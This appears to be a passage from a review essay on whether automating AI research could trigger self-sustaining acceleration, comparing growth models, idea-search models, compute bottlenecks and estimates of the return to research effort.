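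The ceiling on software improvement is even more uncertain. Software cannot improve forever, because no program could give a pocket calculator the abilities of a top expert. To estimate how much room is left, Davidson and Houlden compare AI training with human learning. They suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28 calculations, while a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^24 in 30 years of learning. On these figures, training could become 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. They allow for anything from a 100-fold to a million-fold improvement.

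Davidson and Houlden then add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements beyond the brain. People learn from little data relative to the number of connections in their brains, they spend only a small part of their lives studying the subject they work on, and signals in their brains travel slowly. In total, Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limit. They admit that much of this is guesswork and that gains in training efficiency of this size would be much larger than any on record.

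In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings. Progress then slows, although most of the potential improvement remains.

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with different values and measured the results in years of AI progress at recent rates, counting gains from both software and computing power. They put the chance of at least three years of progress in one year at about 60 per cent, and the chance of at least ten at about 20 per cent. Thirty years of progress in one year would require a ceiling about 30 factors of ten away or an entirely new approach to AI. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little faith in the exact numbers.

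The initial speed-up can produce rapid progress even when r is below 1. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI software has recently doubled in research value every three months. If we ignore the ceiling and use an r of 0.6 with their central values for everything else, full automation cuts the doubling time to about 11 days. Because of diminishing returns, each doubling then takes 15 per cent longer than the last. After 15 doublings, the pace has fallen back to one every three months, and the software is about 30,000 times more valuable for research. The company gets there in about a year and a half, compared with nearly four years at the old pace.

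Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that easy discoveries could run out before full automation. If an agent workforce could speed up research 30-fold, slightly weaker systems might already have sped it up 10-fold and made many of the easy discoveries. Software would then be closer to its ceiling and r would be lower, so the later explosion would be smaller than the main simulation predicts. When they simulated gradual automation to test this, their broad conclusions held. Letting the company use some of its gains to shorten training runs also made little difference.

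### Loops through chips and the wider economy

Holding computing power fixed leaves out other ways AI could increase its own research effort. Agents that design better chips make computing cheaper, so a company can afford more agents. Agents that increase the output of the whole economy also increase the money available for research and chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these feedback loops in one model, in which progress in each research sector can raise productivity in the others. Growth keeps accelerating if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. This can happen even if r is below 1 in a given sector.

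Whether growth becomes explosive depends on how much of the economy's income goes to workers, how quickly returns diminish in the technology sectors, and what share of tasks machines perform. Using estimates of diminishing returns partly from Bloom and colleagues, Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 13 per cent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and that automating 8 per cent would double the economy's long-run growth rate. Automating research on computer hardware has an especially large effect because its returns have diminished much more slowly than those of other sectors. Automating a task there contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in the production of ordinary goods.

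In the best-known simulation by Davidson and colleagues, which they calibrated to trends in AI progress, AI takes over all software research and only 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere. The model reaches a singularity within six years. This figure depends heavily on the Cobb–Douglas assumption, which prevents the remaining human tasks from becoming a hard bottleneck. They call the calculation illustrative and say bottlenecks matter in reality. They also note that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to explode.

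Machines have taken over far more than 13 per cent of the work people did in 1800, most obviously in farming, and growth has not exploded, which is some reason to take bottlenecks seriously. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) argue that large numbers of AI workers would make each additional one less valuable, because output would increasingly depend on whatever only people can do, and so the boost to growth would fade. Davidson and colleagues reply that automation could keep spreading to new tasks fast enough to offset this effect. In that case, the timing depends on how fast AI learns the remaining human tasks, which the six-year simulation does not estimate.

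In their review of growth theory, Trammell and Korinek also emphasize production. They find that fully automating production would by itself greatly raise economic growth, since machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not cause it alone. This is compatible with very fast progress in AI software, because a technology can improve a thousand-fold while the economy grows only a little faster.

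All these calibrations rely on returns to research that economists measured while effort was growing steadily. The returns to a sudden jump in effort might be quite different. Cunningham and colleagues, who derive their own condition for self-sustaining acceleration, leave it to future research to measure returns outside steady growth and to estimate their condition with economic feedback included.

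### Fast progress without self-amplification

More spending on research can look very much like a feedback loop, since both make progress faster. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the two with a quantity that he calls the reproduction number. The name recalls epidemiology, where a disease spreads if each patient infects more than one other person. For AI research it is:

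reproduction number = χ × a / σ

Here *a* is how strongly an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment in the next system, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. When the reproduction number is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one generation of AI to the next, and when it is below 1 they shrink. If capability is the logarithm of A, the simple feedback loop described earlier has *a* equal to λ and σ equal to β, so if none of the gain is lost (χ = 1), the reproduction number is r.

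Baseline research productivity, which covers computing power, spending and human effort, does not appear in the formula. Raising the baseline tenfold makes every doubling ten times as fast, but with λ at 0.7 and β at 1, each doubling still takes 1.23 times as long as the one before. In Burtsev's basic model, a company can therefore progress very quickly without being in a self-amplifying regime, and a company that has just entered one may not visibly accelerate at first. Computing power can still change the regime indirectly, for example if it lets more of each gain reach the next system.

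Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback. He set the baseline so that AI without feedback reaches human-level general ability in 24 years, roughly in line with expert surveys. He placed superhuman ability at a higher point on the same scale.

| Strength of feedback (*a*) | Years to human-level ability | Years to superhuman ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
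| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

When *a* is 0.5, the reproduction number stays below 1, but feedback still brings superhuman ability forward by 22 years. These dates are not forecasts, since Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to illustrate different patterns and notes that no direct measurements of them exist.

Self-amplification is temporary in all the simulations where it occurs. As AI approaches the limits of its research paradigm, progress gets harder until the reproduction number drops below 1. A major breakthrough can raise those limits and start another temporary period of amplification. The gains from each period remain, so a temporary acceleration can leave AI permanently more advanced than it would otherwise have been.

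The time an improvement takes to reach the next generation also limits the loop's speed. If the reproduction number is 2 and each cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can double at most once every six months, however much research the company does in between. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* similarly argues that some feedback loops are extremely short, but that they cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research and would probably saturate if nothing else improved. In its account, growth would accelerate as machines replaced slower human steps, then settle at a fast but constant rate, and eventually reach the limits of the technology.

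Improvements can also spread between companies. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three companies each have a reproduction number below 1, but they share so many of their advances that the group is self-amplifying. Even with 20 per cent less research effort, AI goes from human-level to superhuman ability in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years when companies share little. Measurements inside one company could therefore miss self-amplification across the industry.

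Burtsev concludes that rapid gains in AI capability are neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. To establish self-amplification, a laboratory would have to measure how much each improvement in its agents adds to later research, how much of that addition reaches the next system, and how quickly further improvements become harder.

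## Search models in which humans and machines find different ideas

The simplest growth models treat an AI agent as a quantity of research effort, so enough agents can replace any human researcher. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out an implication of this logic and finds it implausible: some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

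If no number of students could make certain discoveries, those discoveries lie outside their reach. Reach is the share of a field's possible discoveries that a given kind of researcher can make. When people and agents differ in reach, the number of easy discoveries left in a field depends partly on who is looking. The argument that agents face the same depletion as people rests on the assumption that this number depends only on the field.

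### The apple-picking model

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, by Cunningham and Shetty (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, represents the ideas in a field as apples on a tree. People can reach every apple. Robots are cheaper but can only reach apples up to a certain height, though they may pick low ones that people have overlooked. An apple is "low-hanging" if an agent can find the idea it represents.

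Let h be the agents' reach, x_H the spending on human researchers and x_A the spending on agents. People and agents find the ideas within their reach at speeds s_H and s_A. Then:

share of ideas remaining = h·e^(−s_H·x_H − s_A·x_A) + (1−h)·e^(−s_H·x_H)

The first term covers ideas that both people and agents can find, and the second covers ideas that only people can find. Suppose agents can reach 60 per cent of ideas (h = 0.6) and search five times as fast as people for the same money (s_A = 5, s_H = 1). The table shows the percentage of ideas that remain.

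| Total spending | Agents only | People only | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 62 | 82 | 62 |
| 0.36 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 41 | 41 | 29 |
| 2 | 40 | 14 | 10 |

Agents start much faster, but they can never get below 40 per cent. People working alone overtake them at about 0.9 units of spending.

The best plan is to spend on agents until the same money would find more ideas if it went to people. That happens after 0.36 units. By then, 10 per cent of all ideas remain within the agents' reach and 40 per cent remain outside it. Agents search five times as fast, but only a fifth of the remaining ideas are available to them, so the two are equally productive. All further spending should go to people. In general, the switch comes at:

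x_A = (1/s_A) × ln[h(s_A − s_H) / ((1−h)s_H)]

From then on, the agents' contribution is a fixed saving. The best plan achieves as much as human-only research would with about a third of a unit more spending, whether the total budget is one unit or a hundred.

In the row for 0.9 units, agents alone and people alone each leave 41 per cent of ideas undiscovered. The research equation represents both cases with the same level of technology, A. This single measure can mislead because it does not show how many of the remaining ideas agents can find. After human research, agents can find more than half of them, so a company that brings in agents will progress rapidly. After agent research, they can find almost none, so a company that adds more agents will make almost no further progress.

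This also affects the return to research effort, r. Cunningham and Shetty show how to fit their model into the research equation so that human effort has a constant return, while the return to agent effort declines as spending rises. In this example, the r for agents working alone is about half the human value after 0.36 units and a twelfth of it after 0.9. An r estimated from the history of human research could therefore be much too high for agents with limited reach.

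### Jumps, plateaus and self-improvement

The model implies that each new generation of agents will bring a jump in progress followed by a plateau. If people spend another unit after the agents stall, 18 per cent of ideas remain undiscovered. Suppose a new generation can then reach 80 per cent of the tree instead of 60. If ideas are spread evenly over the tree, spending another 0.36 units on agents reduces the remainder to 9 per cent, and the agents stall again. Making the original agents ten times as fast would not have the same effect, because they still could not reach 40 per cent of the tree.

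Cunningham and Shetty see early signs of this pattern in agents' work on small language models and on the Erdős problems, a collection of open questions in mathematics. They expect overall progress to look smoother than it does in the model, because companies release new models often, human discoveries create openings for agents, and people also use AI as an assistant.

The model also implies that two agents are worth less than two people. In the example, the first 0.36 units of spending on agents find as many ideas as 0.69 units spent on people. The next 0.36 units add only as much as 0.18 units spent on people. These agents can never replace more than 0.92 units of human research, however much a company spends on them.

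If humans and machines find different ideas, it is harder to express an agent's ability in human working time. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. Cunningham and Shetty suggest a similar measure for research, the amount of spending at which people and agents have made equal progress. This amount depends on the starting point, because an agent will do much worse on a program that other agents have already improved. For agents in March 2026, they estimate it at about one week of professional work in one passage and around a month in another. They call the longer estimate a very loose reading of the evidence.

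Agents that work on AI research can extend their own reach. In a second version of the model, each generation of agents finds every idea within its reach, and the next generation's reach rises by b points for every additional point of ideas it finds. Progress without human help is self-sustaining only if f × b is greater than 1, where f is the density of ideas just above the current reach.

If b is 0.8 and f is 1.5, one extra percentage point of reach adds 1.2 points in the next generation and 1.44 in the one after. If f is only 1, the gains are 0.8 points and then 0.64, and they total just four points over all later generations. Progress could therefore accelerate in a dense part of the tree and stop accelerating when the agents reach a sparser part. Nobody knows the shape of the tree, and Cunningham and Shetty describe this version as a proof of concept.

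The model leaves out several things that could change these results:

- It counts only what agents do by themselves, and ignores how much they speed up human researchers.
- It assumes that finding one idea does not help anyone find the next, although people direct their search using what they have learned.
- It ignores the computing power that experiments require.
- It assumes that no new apples grow. If human discoveries keep creating small improvements for agents to find, the agents' advantage will be renewed each time and could exceed the fixed saving in the example.

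Tadepalli adds that the model treats AI labour as abundant, so the cost of running agents never restricts self-improvement. Tadepalli's alternative separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of computing power produces on those tasks, and neither can replace the other. Under Tadepalli's assumption about how easily one task can substitute for another, AI that can do half the tasks could raise research output at most sixfold, even with unlimited computing power. For AI that can do 90 per cent of tasks, the limit is about 370-fold. But if a company's chips supply only twice as much labour as its human staff, agents that can do every task would triple its research output.

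With a fixed stock of chips, acceleration can sustain itself only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles both the labour the chips supply and the limit that human-only tasks impose. Tadepalli's model excludes shortages of computing power for training and experiments. It also measures technology with a single number, so it cannot represent the difference between a field searched by people and one searched by agents.

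### Growth spurts

Even if there are plenty of ideas within the agents' reach, progress may stall because those ideas all concern the same part of a technology. Cunningham and colleagues consider AI software with two necessary components, of which agents can improve only one. If the computing costs of the components add up, overall efficiency A depends on the efficiency of each component as follows:

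1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose a system has two components that each use 50 hours of computing time. If agents make the second component ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 hours to 55, so the whole system becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Making it a hundred times as efficient reduces the total to 50.5 hours, a 1.98-fold gain. No improvement to the second component alone can double the system's efficiency.

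Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting pattern a growth spurt. At first, a 1 per cent improvement in the second component makes the whole system 0.5 per cent more efficient, which may be enough for a feedback loop to accelerate. After the component has improved tenfold, another 1 per cent improvement makes the system less than 0.1 per cent more efficient. The loop therefore weakens, and the growth spurt can end, even if the second component remains as easy to improve as before.

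Agents are probably most helpful where they can test a change quickly and at low cost. Cunningham and colleagues cite running a finished model more efficiently and getting better answers from it as examples, and expect smaller gains in designing new model architectures. Cunningham and Shetty similarly expect agents to struggle with pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text, because testing whether a change works at full scale is slow and expensive.

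The calculation holds the first component fixed, but a real company would presumably move its human researchers to whichever component limits the system. Progress would then slow towards the pace at which people can improve that component, rather than stop. Agents might also learn to improve it later, which could start another spurt.

An acceleration may also be narrow in the abilities it improves, because the feedback loop only requires AI to get better at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that abilities with easily checked results, including much of mathematics and programming, would advance quickly while more practical abilities lagged for lack of data.

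### Searching combinations that people could not screen

The basic apple-picking model assumes that people can find every idea that agents can. Recombination models, in which new ideas are combinations of old ones, leave more room for discoveries that people would miss. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) compares combining ideas to cross-pollinating existing plant varieties to breed better ones. Ten varieties can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, so the number of possible crosses grows much faster than the number of varieties. Potential ideas are therefore abundant in his model, and the ultimate limit on progress is the capacity to turn them into usable ones.

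*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) applies this approach to AI. Its model includes the burden of knowledge by assuming that a researcher can draw on only A^k of the A ideas that exist, where k is between 0 and 1. If k is 0.5, a researcher knows or can find 10 ideas out of 100 (10 per cent), but only 100 out of 10,000 (1 per cent). Yet the number of combinations of these ideas rises from about a thousand to about 10^30. Most of the combinations are worthless, and people have already discovered many of the good ones.

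AI can raise k by finding relevant papers, which reduces the burden of knowledge. It can also predict which combinations will work, which makes the enormous number of possibilities easier to search. Agrawal and colleagues expect such tools to partly overcome the burden of knowledge and depletion. They give the two effects separate parameters, whereas the research equation combines both in β.

In one limiting case, the model reduces to the research equation with β equal to 1−k. Better literature search that raised k from 0.5 to 0.7 would then lower β from 0.5 to 0.3. Agents could therefore lower β, since they can read far more than any person, but this result partly follows from the model's assumptions. β cannot exceed 1 in this case, while Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of more than 3 for the American economy and more than 6 for several crops.

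Agrawal, McHale and Oettl later proposed a model that fits current AI more closely, in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2023). They note that today's systems mostly search fixed sets of designs, such as molecules or lines of code, instead of freely combining all human ideas. A predictive model ranks the candidates by probability of success, and researchers test them in that order until one works or the next test would cost more than its expected return.

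Suppose 10 out of 1,000 candidate molecules work, and each test costs 2 per cent of the value of a success. Without useful predictions, each test has a 1 per cent chance of success, so a company would expect to lose money by testing. Then an AI system produces a list of 50 candidates that includes five of the ten working molecules. Each test on the list has a 10 per cent chance of success, and the company can expect to find a drug after about ten tests, so testing becomes profitable again in a field that had looked exhausted.

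Even with better predictions, the company gradually uses up its good candidates. Once it has tested all 50, 950 remain and only five of them work. A random test now has about a 0.5 per cent chance of success, half the original chance. To keep finding drugs at the same rate, the company must improve its predictions again or find a new set of molecules. The basic model leaves out learning from tests, but Agrawal and colleagues extend it to cases where scientists deliberately test unlikely candidates to improve later predictions.

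Agrawal and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation than depletion for the historical decline in research productivity. Many research frontiers are now in biology, where scientists lack predictive theories like those that physics provided for earlier technologies. If that is the main reason for the decline, AI predictions could reverse some of it. They don't estimate how much of the decline this explains.

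Testing may limit the benefit of better predictions. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) divides research into choosing a question, finding an approach, generating a specific design and testing it. AI currently helps most with generating designs, especially when there are too many possibilities to check one by one, the goal is clear and there are enough data. In drug development, AI can screen billions of molecules, but clinical trials still take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug. Software is different because most testing also happens on computers.

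Oettl expresses research productivity as the product of productivity at each of the four stages. Taken literally, this formula is too optimistic, because it implies that a tenfold improvement in design would raise overall productivity tenfold even if testing did not improve. The drug example suggests that design and testing are poor substitutes, as in Tadepalli's model. The formula also doesn't show whether agents could learn to choose good questions, which Oettl thinks requires human judgement, at least for now.

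### How many agents can work at once

A company could run many tests at once to try to overcome slow testing, but it would then pay for tests that an early success would have made unnecessary, and some experiments cannot begin until others have finished. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that such limits apply to research in general. Trammell is head of economics at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI.

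In the research equation, duplication reduces the gains from extra researchers, but a large enough workforce could still reach any speed of progress. Trammell objects that no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes. They would have to identify, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Better simulators might let them do more of this work in parallel, but someone would have to develop those simulators first.

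Trammell therefore proposes that effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the research inputs or the technology for dividing and coordinating their work. If a company goes from 100 agents to a million and λ is 0.5, the research equation implies that progress becomes 100 times as fast. But if the company's tools can coordinate only 10,000 agents, progress becomes just ten times as fast and the other 990,000 agents add nothing.

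For a feedback loop, what matters is how quickly this limit rises:

| Improvement in coordination technology | Effect of automating AI research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the growth in research inputs | The usual models still apply |
| Slower than research inputs but faster than the technology itself | Progress still accelerates without limit, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | Growth may be faster, but it does not keep accelerating |

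In this model, an r above 1 is still necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient. Trammell believes that a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter constraint, which would make the missing parameter hard to estimate from historical data. The argument includes no measurements to support this, but the belief is plausible because no field has ever multiplied its researchers a thousandfold within a year.

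Agents may be easier to coordinate than people. Copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experimental records without years of training, so Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together. But their similarity is also a weakness. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. In the apple tree analogy, extra copies of a model search the same branches, while a different kind of agent might reach others. Current agents are much less diverse than human teams, though developers may eventually be able to make them more diverse.

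Trammell's argument is about the number of researchers, so it applies less to agents that become more intelligent or get better at choosing which experiments to run. It includes no estimate of where the limit lies. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The experiment would have to distinguish the limits of parallel work from depletion, because larger groups also use up the easy improvements sooner.

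## Estimates of diminishing returns in AI research itself

Growth models and search models both leave open whether r, the return to research effort, is above the threshold of 1 for AI software. Several groups have estimated r, mostly from data on years when people did nearly all the research. Tadepalli compares the results and finds central values from about 0.8 to 4, on both sides of the threshold.

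### Dividing one growth rate by another

In the research equation, algorithmic efficiency grows at a rate proportional to R^λ × A^(−β). Rising effort pushes this rate up and depletion pushes it down. If the rate stays constant, the two must cancel out:

λ × growth of effort = β × growth of efficiency

Rearranging gives the usual way to estimate r:

r = λ/β = growth of efficiency / growth of effort

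The formula holds only while progress is steady. Suppose λ and β are both 1, so the true r is 1, and effort and efficiency both grow at 50 per cent a year (continuously compounded). If new investment then raises effort growth to 100 per cent a year, efficiency still grows at 50 per cent at first, so the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth falls to 0.5 even though research has not become harder. The ratio recovers to 0.73 after one year and 0.88 after two. In a field where progress is slowing, the ratio is too high.

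Cunningham and colleagues think past algorithmic progress was smooth enough for the formula to work approximately, but they don't expect this to last if AI systems begin to speed up research. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have more than doubled every year since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which already gives some reason for doubt.

### Estimates by field

Much of the debate starts from Epoch AI's estimates for several kinds of software, including the computer chess estimate in the 2024 survey by Erdil and colleagues. Epoch AI measured progress by how much less computing power or data a program needed to reach the same performance, and measured effort by the number of researchers in the field.

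| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 | n/a |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | n/a |
| Satisfiability solvers (testing whether logical conditions are compatible) | 3.5 | n/a |

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson conclude from these and other data that r is probably above 1. Of these fields, they give computer vision the most weight, and they report that a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI found an r at least as high for language models. As a check, they also look at algorithms of all kinds. The median class of algorithm became 28 per cent more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers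 and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year, which gives an r of about 4. They advise treating that figure with particular caution.

Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates upwards. Most of the data cover only the efficiency of training, but developers also improve models after training, for example with better prompts and tools, and these gains multiply with the others. That might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities, which efficiency measures largely miss, might raise it by another factor of two. Their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if computing power stops growing, because researchers would then have to work around a shortage of experiments.

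The measured evidence for an r above 1 is weaker than the first range suggests. The computer vision estimate could be as low as 0.8 before any adjustment, and both upward adjustments are judgements. The second range applies to a feedback loop that runs through software alone, and 1 lies in the middle of that range in proportional terms. Choosing fields where progress has been fast also makes a high estimate of r more likely. Forethought notes that nearly half of all classes of algorithms have barely improved over several decades.

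### Cheaper agents and more capable agents

Most of these figures concern the cost of training a model. The number of agents a company can run depends on the cost of using a trained model, so Tadepalli gives half the weight to an estimate based on that cost. Gundlach and colleagues derived this estimate from the prices of openly available models that reach the same score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of better hardware. The other half comes from three measures of training efficiency. Tadepalli divides the combined figure by the growth of laboratory staff and gets an r of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

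That average conceals a large disagreement. Dividing each growth rate by the same growth in staff gives:

| Measure of efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
| Cost of using a trained language model | 1.4 |
| Training language models | 1.2 |
| Training image-recognition models | 1.1 |
| Training gains that also work at small scale | 0.1 |

Tadepalli's model also requires the range of tasks that agents can do to grow fast enough. METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of this growth to software, and estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. The resulting return on capability is 3.45, well above 1. But the 60 per cent figure comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and nobody has measured how well one research task can substitute for another.

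Both returns exceed 1 in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability, because it depends on the ranges chosen. The simulations are more useful for finding out which number matters most. When they are ranked by efficiency growth, self-sustaining acceleration occurs in none of the slowest fifth and in 85 per cent of the fastest fifth.

### Whose effort to count

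Tadepalli's comparison includes two estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025): 1.9 for language models (with a range from 1.1 to 3.2) and 1.3 for computer vision (0.7 to 2.1). There is a good case for their view that the debate needs experiments, because neither side of the ratio is easy to measure.

Researchers usually estimate effort in a field by counting its papers or its staff. A count of papers about language leaves out ideas from other fields. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses shortcut connections between layers that came from work on image recognition. Counting every vision paper would overstate the effort, since most of them did nothing for language models. A count of laboratory staff leaves out university researchers, even though the laboratories use their published ideas.

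These choices can determine the result. Staff at the leading laboratories grew by roughly 130 per cent a year, while research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grew by about 23 per cent. If Tadepalli had divided the same efficiency growth by the sector-wide figure, r would have been above 4 instead of 1.07. The true value is presumably between the two, because an engineer at an unrelated company contributes little to the best models.

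Measures of progress are not much better. Language models' average growth rate is available for a period of about a decade, but no reliable yearly series exists, so an estimate of r has to assume that progress was constant. Progress may have sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but the average would not show this.

Even with better data, applying the estimates to full automation would require extrapolation, because automation might multiply research effort far faster than it grew in any of the data. Nobody knows how much research a single system much smarter than today's would add, either.

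### Computing power behind the discoveries

In all the AI data, researchers had more computing power every year, so some of the progress that the estimates attribute to people may have come from running more and larger experiments.

If experimental compute counts as research effort, r for language models is close to 1, because research inputs and training efficiency both roughly triple every year. About two-thirds of research spending goes on computing power, which has grown about 3.7-fold a year, and the other third goes on staff. Agents replace only the staff. Under the Cobb–Douglas assumption, where extra labour partly makes up for scarce computing power, r for a feedback loop with fixed computing power is only a third of the measured value. Forethought's range of 1 to 4 would fall to between 0.3 and 1.3.

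The answer then depends on how well labour can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. A laboratory that can easily replace researchers with computers should shift its spending towards computers in response, while the amount of computing per researcher should hardly change in one that needs both in fixed proportions.

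The elasticity of substitution between computing and staff is the percentage by which the ratio of computing to staff rises when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing. If it is above 1, the two inputs can replace each other well enough for a feedback loop to continue with a fixed amount of computing, provided r is also above 1. If it is below 1, the shortage of computing eventually caps research effort, and progress could accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as research advanced.

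Whitfill and Wu's basic model gives an elasticity of 2.58. Their second model assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the best models of the time. The best models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The second model gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more large experiments.

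The data cannot show which model is right. They cover only 27 firm-years, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for experimental compute. Based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every firm in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. The number of frontier-sized experiments therefore never changes in their data. An input that stays constant whatever its price will look irreplaceable, so the second result depends a good deal on this assumption, which Whitfill and Wu admit could be badly wrong. The first result is also uncertain, because the elasticity falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when computing prices are calculated differently.

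More recent figures add to the doubt about the one-third ratio. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research and development computing in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90 per cent for experiments, though the two estimates may define research differently. A constant error in the ratio would matter little, but if the ratio changed over the years, it would distort both results.

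Forethought gives reasons why agents might need fewer large experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Agents could also catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop it once the result is clear. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size. Whitfill and Wu point out that this last advantage disappears if researchers have to test ideas on models close to the frontier, because better algorithms make the frontier model more powerful as well.

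Growth in computing power may also have made new easy discoveries possible. Forethought suggests that each increase in scale let researchers find the easy improvements for models of that size, which nobody had tried to improve before. If computing power stopped growing, no new easy improvements would appear this way, and ideas would get harder to find faster than in the historical data.

There is some evidence that gains in AI efficiency depend mostly on scale. Gundlach and colleagues retrained old model designs with and without individual innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. The r of 0.1 in the table comes from this result. Cunningham and colleagues offer a more hopeful interpretation, that researchers found improvements for large models because they expected to build large models. With fixed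 computing power, they suggest, researchers would look for other improvements, as university laboratories already do. If so, the historical r is little evidence for either fast or slow progress with fixed computing power.

### The threshold for one index point

Cunningham and colleagues turn the question round and ask how much each improvement in AI has to help research for the loop to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Their condition is:

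return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is estimated at about 1, because training efficiency, laboratory staff and computing power have all roughly tripled each year. The last factor, which converts gains in training efficiency into index points, is about 6.5. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency therefore raises the index by about 0.065 points, and a doubling raises it by about 4.5. The factor comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of computing power, and it assumes that better algorithms raise the index just as more computing power does.

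Only the middle factor is missing. Suppose a new model scores one point higher and makes research x per cent more productive. With a return of 1, the extra research eventually makes algorithms x per cent more efficient, which adds 0.065x points. The loop gains strength if this gain is larger than the original point, so x must exceed 1/0.065, or about 15. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research more than about 15 per cent more productive.

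The threshold is inversely proportional to the return to research. If the return is 0.5, the same extra research yields half the gain in efficiency, and x has to reach about 31. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress, which vary widely with the scale of the models and with whether the estimates include improvements after training. If research effort triples each year, these estimates imply the following thresholds, given as logarithmic percentages, which are close to ordinary percentages when small.

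| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, frontier models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (pretraining, main estimate) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all methods) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all methods, higher estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain per point at about 9 per cent, which is below the threshold in the first four rows but above it in the last. Their conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends on the return being close to 1. It would reverse at a return of about 1.8, which is well within Forethought's first range and slightly below Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models.

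Research effort may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out because they don't know how much of total research spending it represents. Dividing one growth rate by another gives the wrong answer after a jump like this.

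### How much faster engineers say they work

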